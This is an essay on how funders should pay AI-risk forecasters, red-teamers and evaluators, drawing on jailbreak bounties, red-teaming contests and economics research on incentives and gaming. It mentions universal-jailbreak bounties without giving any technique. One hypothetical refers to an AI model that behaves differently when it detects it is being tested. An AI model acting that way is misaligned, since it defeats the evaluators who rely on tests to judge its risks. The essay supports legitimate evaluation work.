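# How to pay AI-risk forecasters, red-teamers and evaluators

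## The three jobs and the ways to pay for them

Forecasting, red-teaming and evaluation are three kinds of expert work that funders buy to learn how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is or may become. A forecaster estimates what AI systems will do and by when, usually as a probability. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the weakness. An evaluator tests a system, or reviews the developer's own tests, and reports on its abilities, its risks or its safeguards. Foundations, AI companies and governments all pay for such work. Some pay by the hour, some pay salaries, and some pay only if the red-teamer finds a weakness or the forecaster turns out to be right.

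A funder has to decide how much of the pay to guarantee. A fixed fee pays someone for taking part or for time worked, whatever the result. Outcome pay depends on a measured result, such as a forecast's accuracy or a confirmed flaw. Mixed pay combines a fixed fee with a smaller amount of outcome pay. The best choice may well differ from job to job, because the jobs produce different things.

### What each job delivers

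Forecasters produce numerical estimates for specific dates and explain their reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy in past forecasting contests, also take part. Each survey has five or six questions. One asks what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027, 2030 and 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. For each year, panelists give a middle estimate, a low one (with a one in four chance that the truth lies below it) and a high one, and write a few sentences of explanation. The money comes largely from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $1,071,000 over two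 years to set up the panel.

A red-teamer delivers an attack that works. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) offered $50,000, double its earlier reward, for a "universal jailbreak" of its newest models, meaning an input that gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful requests. The jailbreak has to defeat a set of biological-safety challenges that OpenAI fixed in advance, and OpenAI's staff can run it themselves. Governments also pay for attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the prizes. ARIA, the UK's funding agency for high-risk research, has a programme called *Scaling Trust* that will put AI agents to work in a small experimental economy and reward red teams for demonstrating weaknesses in it.

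Evaluators deliver a judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, published its review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After reading the argument and some unpublished material, METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It uses AI companies' models free of charge but, unlike some other evaluators, takes no money from the companies.

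The border between red-teaming and evaluation is blurry. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and score how much it helped. The two would look much the same to an observer, since both involve an expert typing at a chatbot. But the payer gets a reproducible attack from red-teaming and an informed opinion from expert probing, and that difference matters a great deal when paying by result.

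### The forms of pay

The simplest fixed fee is an hourly rate. OpenTrain AI's *LLM Red-Teamer for Adversarial Testing and Evaluation* (2026), a job advert on a platform for freelancers, offers $40 to $65 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. A flat fee covers a whole task or period. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, which a US think tank runs to inform policy analysis, pays forecasters $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work. That is $20 to $25 an hour, and less for anyone who is slower or more thorough.

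Salaries and grants are fixed fees that cover longer periods. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. An organisation that receives a grant decides how to pay its own people, so they may not be paid only a fixed fee. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a grant, and the institute pays its panelists a set sum per survey ($166.67 for experts, $83.33 for superforecasters) plus prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written reasons.

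Outcome pay comes in several forms. A piece rate is a set sum for each unit of output, say $100 for every confirmed flaw. An accuracy bonus goes to forecasters whose scores pass some mark. A prize goes to whoever does best in a contest, so what one person earns depends on everyone else. A bounty is a reward offered in advance to whoever reports a flaw that meets stated conditions, however many others are trying. A prize pool has a known total cost, while the cost of a bounty depends on how many people succeed, unless the funder caps it. Gray Swan's contest with the UK institute split a $171,800 pool among 161 of the thousands who entered, a little over $1,000 each on average. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026.

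The clearest example of mixed pay comes from outside AI. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes how it pays academics to predict the results of social science studies. They get $200 for each half-year in which they complete 80% of the surveys, and after a full year the more accurate half get another $300. For a panelist with an even chance of landing in that half, the bonus is worth $150 on average, a bit over a quarter of the expected yearly total of $550. The fixed pay is also conditional, though much more loosely than the bonus, because the platform can disqualify people who click through the surveys without engaging.

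### What pay can change, and who carries the risk

Economists usually separate three effects of a pay scheme. The most obvious is on effort. A forecaster paid for accuracy may read for another hour or revisit an old forecast when the news changes. This only works if the forecaster wasn't working as hard as they could and if the extra work improves the forecast. Neither is a safe assumption for a specialist who already cares about the subject.

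Pay also affects what people choose to work on. Gray Swan offered prizes for finding many breaks, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, and for flagging cases where a model refused a harmless request. A prize for the number of breaks tempts people to repeat one easy trick with small variations, while a prize for the first break sends them towards targets nobody has broken. Some people will game whatever the funder measures, raising the measure without doing more of the work it stands for. Murphy and colleagues keep their criteria for judging written reasons secret for this reason. Funders can also steer people without changing their pay. RAND asks its forecasters to look after questions that have few forecasts or are about to close, and still pays them the same $200 a month.

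The third effect is sorting, or who joins, stays and leaves. Outcome pay tends to attract people who expect to do well and can manage financially if they don't. A fixed fee attracts careless forecasters as much as careful ones, so the funder has to tell them apart. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, most places go to people with a good record on RAND's own site, and a few to people who ranked in the top 50 elsewhere. The amount of pay also affects who joins and stays, whatever form it takes. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that the organisation needs staff who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and so has to compete with those companies for them.

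Outcome pay moves risk from the funder to the worker, which a budget doesn't show. Suppose a skilled red-teamer would need 100 hours for a serious attempt at the $50,000 bounty and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. The attempt costs them $5,000 in lost wages, so they break even on average only if their chance of success is at least one in ten. At exactly one in ten, nine out of ten such people would work for two and a half weeks and get nothing. Someone with a good salary and a taste for puzzles may not mind, but a freelancer with rent to pay will probably want a risk premium, meaning better odds or a bigger reward, before trying. The basic argument for keeping some of the pay fixed is that a funder who pays many people can absorb a run of failures more easily than any one of them can.

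The right size for the premium depends on how much luck affects the result. Outcome pay encourages effort if the result mostly reflects the worker's actions, but if it mostly reflects chance, the funder pays extra for a gamble that gives nobody much reason to work harder.

### Four questions to ask of each job

How well a job suits outcome pay depends on four features: how much luck affects the result, whether anyone can check it, how soon they can, and whether the payer would prefer one answer to another.

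| | Forecaster | Red-teamer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the result? | Yes, once the answer is in | Mostly, by running the attack again | Single findings yes, the overall verdict rarely |
| How soon? | Weeks to decades | Hours to weeks | Often years, perhaps never |
| How much is luck? | A lot on one question, far less over many | A fair amount, since there may be little to find | Hard to separate from skill |
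| Does the payer prefer one answer? | Seldom | Wants flaws found, but may not want to pay for them or publicise them | Often, if the payer built the system |

Forecasts are often easy to check, because they can be scored once the answer is known. But the question has to be clear, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI in school lessons because panelists had read it in opposite ways. For questions with no outside data, the plan is to use the panel's own best estimates on the closing date, which is a weaker check. In red-teaming, rerunning an attack shows that it works, but someone still has to decide whether the model's answer was harmful enough to count. OpenAI may give a smaller award for a partial success, at its discretion.

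Some parts of an evaluator's work are easier to check than others. Anyone with the survey data can confirm in a few minutes that Anthropic miscounted an answer. The main verdict, that the risk of catastrophe was very low, is much harder to check, because the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in twenty. Paying the evaluator based on outcomes would therefore reward almost any reassuring report.

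Long waits for answers are mainly a problem when paying forecasters. The drug question has one answer due in 2027 and another in 2040, and a bonus that arrives in fourteen years is unlikely to motivate anyone. One compromise is to pay for accuracy on the near dates and hope that it correlates with accuracy on the far ones, but whether it does is an open question.

Luck strongly affects forecasting scores when there are few questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% and another, who knows nothing, says 50%. Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On a single question, the ignorant forecaster gets the better score three times out of ten. The good forecaster comes out ahead about 81% of the time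 over 25 questions of this kind, and about 98% of the time over 100. These figures assume the questions are independent, which is optimistic for AI. If progress speeds up, many questions resolve the same way together, so a hundred answers may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

Red-teamers face a different kind of chance, because even an excellent one will find nothing if the safeguard is very good. To an outsider, this looks the same as not trying.

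A foundation that funds a forecasting panel usually has little to gain from any particular number, although one with strong public views on AI risk may have some preference. An AI company running a bounty wants to hear about flaws, but it also decides which submissions qualify and saves $50,000 on each one it rejects. Its reputation among red-teamers limits how many valid submissions it could reject. The conflict of interest is sharpest for evaluators, because a company would like to hear that its model is safe. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on what they find.

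Direct experiments on how pay affects people are scarce in forecasting and scarcer still in red-teaming and evaluation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people and the rest automated. The incentives ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. The paper's own experiments varied the instructions and left out incentives because AI models played the attackers. Most of what economists know about pay comes from other work, much of it with output that a supervisor can count the same day. Those findings should carry over fairly well to a red-teamer hunting for repeatable flaws, less well to a forecaster answering a question about 2040, and least well to an evaluator whose verdict nobody can score.

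## What outcome pay raises and what it distorts

Outcome pay has its best record in simple manual jobs such as fitting windscreens or planting trees, which show how much it can achieve under nearly ideal conditions.

### Piece rates for work anyone can count

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%, and profits also rose, when the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its fitters from an hourly wage to a piece rate. The change began in January 1994 and spread from town to town over 19 months, so most of the roughly 3,000 fitters worked under both kinds of pay during the study period. The piece rate was about $20 per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour.

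About half of the gain came from the average fitter producing more, which Lazear could measure because he had records of the same people before and after the change. If a typical fitter went from 100 windscreens to 122 while the average across the whole workforce went from 100 to 144, the other 22 must have come from something else. Lazear attributes some of this to sorting, because the company could now hire the most productive fitters and perhaps lost fewer of its fastest ones.

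The half of Safelite's gain that came from sorting may not fully carry over to a funder of AI-safety work. Safelite gained whenever a fast fitter left a competitor to join it, and the competitor's loss didn't matter to Safelite. A foundation that draws a strong evaluator away from another safety organisation gains less, since it presumably wants both organisations to do well. Sorting is a clearer gain when the pay scheme brings in people from outside the field. It also takes time, so a short trial of outcome pay on an existing panel will miss it.

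Something else might have changed at Safelite over those 19 months, which a randomised experiment would control for. Shearer's *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* reports an experiment in which a Canadian tree-planting firm randomly assigned the same planters to piece rates on some days and fixed wages on others. They planted 20% more on piece rates. Because the gain depends on ground conditions, Shearer also used an economic model to estimate it under the firm's usual conditions, and got at least 21.7%. Since the same people worked under both pay schemes, the gain came entirely from effort, and it is close to the half of Lazear's 44% that came from effort.

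Some of the gain wears off. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, a study of planters in British Columbia, found that output on piece rates fell by 3% to 5% as planters worked more days in a row, while output on fixed wages did not decline. The drop is small next to the 20% gain, but it means that a trial lasting a day or two will overstate the benefit of piece rates.

The form of outcome pay also matters. In *Social preferences and the response to incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul compared fruit pickers on a piece rate with similar workers on relative pay, under which one picker's extra effort lowered what the others earned. The average picker was at least 50% more productive on the piece rate. Under relative pay, the pickers held back to spare their colleagues, especially when working beside friends. A prize contest is also relative pay. Thousands of strangers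 attacking chatbots from home are unlikely to hold back for each other's sake, but thirty specialists on a standing panel who meet at the same conferences might, particularly if they can see each other's work.

### How far these gains extend

A funder shouldn't count on a gain of 20%, let alone 44%. In *Financial Incentives and Performance* (2022), Cala, Havranek and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics and looked for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Small, noisy studies reported larger effects than large, precise ones, which suggests bias, because without it the two groups should report about the same effect on average. After correcting for this, they put the average effect in field experiments at about zero. In laboratory experiments they found a partial correlation of 0.07 (plausible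 range 0.01 to 0.14), which they describe as weak.

*Do women respond less to performance pay?*, another pooled analysis, estimates that performance pay raises output by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Cala and colleagues' average may be smaller partly because they include studies of school grades and blood donations as well as work. Their units also make the gains look smaller, because a partial correlation shows how much pay matters relative to everything else that affects output. If a bonus raised everyone's output by 20%, but output varied so much from day to day that its standard deviation equalled its average, the correlation would be only about 0.1.

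I don't think those points resolve the problem, though, because Cala and colleagues checked work tasks separately and still got estimates close to zero. The safest reading is that the windscreen and tree studies show the favourable end of the range, where people do one repetitive task all day and the pay is a large part of their income.

In *Making the right call*, Clemens and Sauermann (2025) studied a call centre that introduced a generous bonus for workers who passed certain performance thresholds. The bonus had no effect on average, but highly skilled workers became more likely to meet the targets. A threshold can only motivate people who are unsure whether they will reach it, and they may be a minority on an expert panel.

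### Work where the best method is unknown

Piece rates get tree planters to work faster at a task they already know how to do. A red-teamer facing a new safeguard doesn't know what will work, and may have to choose between varying an old trick and spending a week on an idea that could fail. Economists call this the choice between exploitation and exploration.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, studied this choice in a laboratory. Each of 379 people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, lemonade colour, and sugar and lemon content from more than six million possible combinations. Everyone began with a letter from the previous manager, who recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district and admitted never having tried another location. The advice was reasonable, but the most profitable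 strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. Someone who moved to the school without changing the recipe would earn less at first.

The groups differed only in their pay.

| Pay | People | Share selling at the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage each round | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11 to 20 only | 47 | 80% |
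| Half the profits from rounds 11 to 20, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are too low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with a payoff if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

People paid a share of all profits mostly stayed in the business district and adjusted the recipe, because every failed experiment cost them money. People on a fixed wage could experiment for free but had no reason to be thorough, and only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried. Among people whose pay depended only on the later rounds, 82% kept such notes. The gap between this group and each of the other two was far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the fixed-wage and profit-share groups was less certain, and their final profits were statistically indistinguishable.

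The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of ignoring early failures. A red-teamer on a short renewable contract who has to show results by month three to get months four to twelve is in roughly the situation shown in the fourth row of the table. A payoff worth $2.50 brought much of the exploration back.

The experiment was an hour-long game of running a simulated lemonade stand, with a best answer to be found, so its result may not carry over to a year of adversarial testing. The result does seem to be reproducible. Ederer reported in a 2025 social media post that a new study of almost 300 Chinese students had replicated the main findings. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment in Shanghai with a smaller American arm of at least 144 people.

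*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of working scientists, points the same way, though its design is weaker. It compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives its investigators long horizons and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder, came with short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal. According to MIT News, the study followed 73 scientists who got Howard Hughes support between 1993 and 1995, and compared them through 2006 with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a government award for highly promising projects. The Howard Hughes scientists produced papers among the most cited in their fields at a much higher rate, and more often took up new topics,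 judging by the keywords on their articles.

The charity didn't choose its investigators at random. Azoulay and colleagues matched scientists on their records and compared changes over time, but a selection panel may see promise that a publication list doesn't show. The appointment also brings prestige and freedom along with patience, and nobody can say which of them caused the effect.

Wu and Luo (2025), in *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers' innovation behavior?*, used a policy change to study performance pay for researchers at Chinese listed firms. Performance pay reduced the number of invention patents, which are more demanding, and increased the number of utility models, which protect smaller improvements. Counting patents was meant to encourage innovation, but researchers earned more by producing more lower-quality work, and the total presumably still looked healthy.

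Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. *Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in Madurai, India, in which 87 people played games such as throwing tennis balls at a target, for rewards that ranged from small to enormous relative to local pay. The people playing for the largest sums tended to do worst. The team also ran experiments in the United States, where a high reward improved performance on some tasks, such as pressing keys quickly.

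The Madurai finding is weak evidence that OpenAI's $50,000 for a universal jailbreak is too much. The players had one nervous session in front of an experimenter, whereas a bounty hunter works alone for weeks and can fail repeatedly in private. The finding is more relevant to a live contest with a time limit and a large prize.

### How strong the outcome part should be

Economists have a standard model of mixed pay that helps to organise this evidence. The contract is

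pay = a + b × measured output

where a is the fixed fee and b is the worker's share of each dollar of measured output. If b is zero, the contract is a pure fixed fee. If b is 1, the worker keeps the full value of anything extra they produce.

Suppose that measured output equals the worker's effort plus luck. Luck averages zero and has variance v, so a higher v means a noisier measure. Each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last, so the model sets the cost of effort e at ½·c·e², where a higher c makes extra effort more costly. One more unit of effort earns the worker their share, b, and costs them c·e. They stop adding effort when the two are equal, at e = b/c, so a larger share buys more effort.

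It also exposes the worker to more luck. The variance of their pay is b²·v, and the risk premium they want is ½·r·b²·v, where r measures how strongly they dislike risk. Funder and worker together therefore gain

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½·r·b²·v

which is the value of the effort, minus what the effort costs, minus the burden of the risk. This total is highest when

b = 1/(1 + r·c·v)

The fixed fee a doesn't appear in the answer. It only has to be large enough for the worker to accept.

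If r·c·v is 0.25, the best b is 0.8, meaning the worker should keep 80 cents of each extra dollar. If r·c·v is 9, the best b is 0.1. A windscreen fitter is near the first case, since luck hardly affects how many windscreens someone fits in a month. Pay for a single forecast is closer to the second case.

A funder can move a job from one case to the other by averaging over more results. If a forecaster's r·c·v is 9 when the measure is the score on one question, the best b is 0.1. Averaging 36 equally noisy, independent questions divides the variance by 36, which lowers r·c·v to 0.25 and raises the best b to 0.8. But questions about AI tend to resolve together. If the luck on any two of them has a correlation of 0.2, the same 36 questions lower r·c·v only to 2, and the best b is one third. Even with hundreds more questions, the best b stays below about 0.36.

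The other two variables, r and c, also matter. Freelancers who need a steady income have a high r. Experts who already work as hard as they reasonably can have a high c, so a bonus would do little except make their income less predictable. The formula is most useful for showing whether to raise or lower a bonus, because no one is going to measure r·c·v precisely for a red-teamer. It also assumes that effort responds only to money, but payment may weaken experts' existing motives.

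### When the measure covers only part of the job

A more serious gap in the model is that the worker does only one task. Most experts do several, and a funder can usually measure some of them but not others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences in 1991.

Suppose an evaluator has 40 hours to spend on an AI model. They spend some of the time running standard tests, which the funder can count. They spend the rest working out whether those tests would catch a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Nobody can count this second kind of work. Each task is worth little without the other, so suppose the value of the evaluation is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed fee, the evaluator has no financial reason to favour either task, so they split the time evenly, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400.

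Now the funder adds a bonus for each completed test. The evaluator works 52 hours instead of 40, but spends 47 of them running tests and 5 thinking. The value is 47 × 5 = 235. The funder's records show that testing has more than doubled and total hours are up 30%, but the evaluation is worth about 40% less.

This problem arises even when luck plays no part. The funder can count tests perfectly, so v is zero and the simple formula recommends b = 1. But Holmström and Milgrom showed that when two tasks compete for the same person's time, the best bonus on the measurable one shrinks, sometimes to zero. This is a reason to pay a fixed fee even to people who would respond strongly to a bonus. They also suggested dividing the job, so that one person runs the tests for a piece rate and another does the thinking for a fixed fee. Then no one is tempted to give up thinking time to run more tests.

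Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the idea in Chinese factories in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018). Managers could see how many items each worker made but not the quality of the items, so Hong and colleagues hired inspectors to check quality in secret. They then introduced a bonus for quantity and collected more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Workers on a flat base wage made many more items, but the quality fell sharply, which the managers would not have seen.

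For workers whose base pay was already a piece rate, Hong and colleagues found a small rise in quantity and no loss of quality. This doesn't show that piece rates preserve quality, because these workers may have traded quality for speed long before the inspectors arrived. The flat-wage workers are the better comparison for a funder considering adding an outcome bonus to a fixed fee, and the quality of their work fell.

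Most earlier studies had not found such a clear trade-off, so the factory result doesn't prove that it happens everywhere. Some evidence from teaching suggests it isn't confined to factories. *The Impact of Teacher Performance Pay Programs on Student Academic Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies presented in April 2026, found that performance pay for teachers raised mathematics results by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered language results by 0.33. Teachers may be moving their effort to the subject where extra drilling raises scores fastest, but this is a guess, as the schemes differ in what they reward.

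### Gaming the count

The factory workers at least made the extra items. Not everyone paid by a count does even that much.

Courty and Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied job-training centres that an American federal programme rewarded for getting trainees into work. A centre reported a trainee's result when that person formally left the programme, and the centre had some control over the date. It could immediately report trainees who had found jobs and keep the others enrolled in case they found one later. It could also delay reporting unsuccessful trainees until a year in which it had already missed its target. Courty and Marschke found that this manoeuvring had a negative effect on the programme's real goal. The federal agency changed its measures as it learned about such tricks, and local managers then learned how to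 game the new ones.

Raising the share of pay tied to outcomes can distort providers' choices more without ruining the programme. In the Netherlands, contracts with organisations that help people into work moved gradually from partly to entirely outcome-based pay. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that providers began cream-skimming, which means picking the clients who were likely to succeed anyway, but that this did little damage to overall results. Full outcome pay, which rewarded placements, seemed to increase job placements among clients who were easier to employ, but those jobs didn't last any longer.

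Some people go further and cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and school administrators in Chicago who had tampered with their pupils' standardised tests. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell the next, and for suspicious answer sheets, such as identical runs of answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. They estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. It became noticeably more common after fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt single out bright-line rules, under which a result just above a threshold counts for much more than one just below it.

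Pay that rises steeply with results causes trouble even when nobody breaks a rule. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large software company whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's total for the quarter. If the rate were 2% on the first $1 million and 10% after that, a $350,000 deal would earn a salesperson $7,000 in a quarter when they stayed below $1 million and $35,000 in a quarter when they had already passed it. If the customer would sign in the better quarter for a further 10% off, the salesperson would lose $3,500 in commission to the discount but still earn $24,500 more than in the weaker quarter. The company would give up $35,000 in revenue.

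Larkin found that real salespeople did much the same. They agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal suited their own commission, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), a post on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, and the average deal was around $350,000. The loss was therefore roughly $21,000 to $28,000 on a typical deal.

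A pay scheme can be worthwhile even if people game it, because the extra work may be worth more than the losses from gaming. In *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, Freeman, Huang and Li studied a Chinese insurance company that raised both its sales targets and the rewards for reaching them. Agents gamed the new scheme in the expected ways, but the gains from higher productivity far outweighed the losses. Insurance sales are easy to count, though, and the insurer could tolerate some manipulation, whereas an AI evaluation that missed a dangerous ability might do much more harm.

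Complicated pay schemes may not raise output much. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Pay for performance schemes and manufacturing worker productivity*, studied a Chinese manufacturer whose pay scheme combined penalties and rewards around a target. They estimate that it produced 4% more output than a plain piece rate with the same wage bill, and that about 31% of workers made mistakes in responding to it. A plain rate gives up a little output, but because it pays the same for every unit, no one gains by moving a result from one month to the next.

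Each of these cases comes from a single organisation or programme, and some may not hold up under reanalysis. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), a large reanalysis published in *Nature*, gives a rough idea of how many. When independent researchers reanalysed published work using other reasonable methods, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. At that rate, one or two of the cases above may be weaker than they look, but it is much less likely that all of them are wrong about people responding to what the payer counts.

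### A test for any proposed measure

Before tying pay to a metric, a funder can hire someone to try to game it. This should be a competent person who won't be doing the actual job. The funder gives them the exact payment rules and a day to earn as much as possible while doing as little of the real work as they can, then compares their hourly earnings with what an honest worker would make.

Say a funder plans to pay red-teamers $100 for every confirmed flaw. An honest red-teamer finds one every two hours, which is $50 an hour. Someone hired to test the payment rule by cheating rewords an attack that already works and gets four more confirmed every hour, which is $400. At those rates the funder should expect mostly reworded attacks. It could count attacks with the same underlying method as one flaw, but then it has to budget for someone to judge whether two methods are the same. The funder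 should test the new rule the same way, as the job-training centres show. If cheating still pays better than honest work after a couple of rounds, the funder should probably go back to a fixed fee.

Next, the funder should list the useful work that would go undone if workers did only what raises the number, and who would notice. For the flaw count, this might include clear write-ups, advice on repairs, and long, failed attempts to break a strong safeguard. The bonus can be fairly large if a reader would notice a bad write-up within a week, but if nobody would notice for a year, the bonus should be small or the job should be split.

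The funder should also look for places where a small change in results causes a large change in pay. A $5,000 bonus for the tenth flaw gives someone who has found nine a strong reason to argue that a doubtful one counts. Paying $500 for each of the first ten flaws costs the same if all ten are found, but the tenth then adds only $500.

Even a careful funder will miss something, so it is worth copying the hidden inspectors from the Chinese factories. Experts deserve to know that someone will check a sample of their work on the points the bonus leaves out, but they needn't know which pieces. The check has to start before the bonus does, to provide a baseline, but it can be small. If 90% of write-ups are acceptable beforehand and the bonus lowers that to 70%, checking 60 write-ups from before and 60 from after would detect the drop about four times in five.

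## Whether payment weakens the motives experts already have

Funders of AI-safety work often want to hire people who care about the subject and might do some of the work for nothing. The model of mixed pay leaves out this motive, because it assumes that people work harder only for money. Psychologists have argued since the early 1970s that paying people who already care about their work can weaken the reasons they had for doing it, an effect economists call crowding out. If the effect is large, offering a bonus could get a funder less work, or worse work, than asking politely.

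### How payment could backfire

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan think people enjoy a task more when they feel they have chosen it. Suppose someone solves puzzles for fun, and an experimenter then offers a dollar for each solution. The solver starts to see the dollar as the reason for solving puzzles, feels less free, and enjoys them less. When the dollars stop, they solve fewer puzzles than someone who was never paid. Deci and Ryan also think a reward can help, because people who win a prize for doing well learn that they are good at the task. Whether a reward helps or harms depends on whether it does more to make people feel skilled or to make them feel less free.

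The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) that a bonus can discourage workers because an employer often knows more about a job than the worker does. An employer with a tedious job to fill has to offer more money, so a worker who sees a generous bonus may reasonably conclude that the job is tedious, or that the employer doesn't trust them to work hard without it. The bonus still encourages effort, but these conclusions put some people off. This happens only if the worker learns something new from the offer. An evaluator who has already tested ten AI models learns nothing about the job from a bonus, though they may learn that a new funder distrusts them.

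In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole argue that people do good deeds partly to show others, and themselves, what kind of person they are. A researcher who reports a dangerous flaw for free looks public-spirited. If there is a $500 reward, onlookers can't tell whether the researcher wanted to help the public or wanted the money, so the researcher gets less credit. Pay should therefore work better when the deed is private. Ariely, Bracha and Meier found this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), in which people pressed keys to raise money for charity. Also paying the participants themselves raised their effort when nobody else would learn how they had done, but did little when others would.

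All of these explanations fit into a small change to the earlier model, in which a worker who earns b for each unit of output chooses effort e = b/c. Suppose each unit is also worth s to the worker for their own reasons, such as interest or a sense of duty. Effort is then

e = (s + b)/c

If being paid at all weakens an expert's existing motive, s, by k, then a payment of b changes effort from s/c to (s − k + b)/c, where c reflects how hard extra effort is. Payment therefore raises effort only if b is larger than k. For example, if c = 1, s = 6 and k = 2, unpaid effort is 6. A payment of 1 lowers it to 5, and a payment of 5 raises it to 9. If the payment stops but the motive stays weakened, effort falls to 4, below the original 6.

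In the model, token payments are the most dangerous kind because they weaken existing motives without adding enough incentive to compensate. The model also implies that payment can't remove more motivation than a person already had. A freelancer who red-teams chatbots only for the hourly rate has an s near zero and so has almost no such motivation to lose, while a volunteer who believes the work may prevent a catastrophe has a lot.

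### The evidence that it does

The best-known summary of the psychology experiments is a meta-analysis of 128 of them by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999). Typically, the experimenter rewarded some people for doing an interesting task, then left everyone alone with it and timed how long they carried on. Rewards for taking part reduced that time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33.

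In these figures, the reward for merely taking part did the most harm, which is evidence against the idea that a fixed fee protects people's motives. Deci and Ryan's explanation is that such a reward controls what people do without telling them they did it well. But the experimenters measured what people did in their free time after the rewards had ended. Funders mostly care about the work people do while they are being paid, so the result matters most to funders whose money will run out or who also hope for some unpaid help.

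Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) looked at performance in 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering about 212,000 people. People who were more interested in a task for its own sake did better at it, with or without incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. The link was weaker where incentives depended directly on performance. Interest predicted the quality of the work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. These are correlations, and some people presumably enjoy a task because they are good at it. Still, an evaluator's report is of little use unless it is good, so evaluation is the kind of work that a loss of interest would harm most.

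The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested small payments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from an intelligence test and a flat 60 shekels for taking part. Students with no bonus got 28.4 questions right on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per right answer, a few US cents, got 23.1. Those who earned one shekel per right answer got 34.7, and those who earned three got 34.1. Effort fell and then rose, as in the worked example.

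Gneezy and Rustichini also sent 180 high-school pupils out in pairs to collect charity donations door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised, paid by the experimenters rather than out of the donations, collected about 154, and pairs promised 10% collected about 219. The pupils already had a reason to work hard because the money went to charity, and even the 10% commission did not quite raise collections to the unpaid level.

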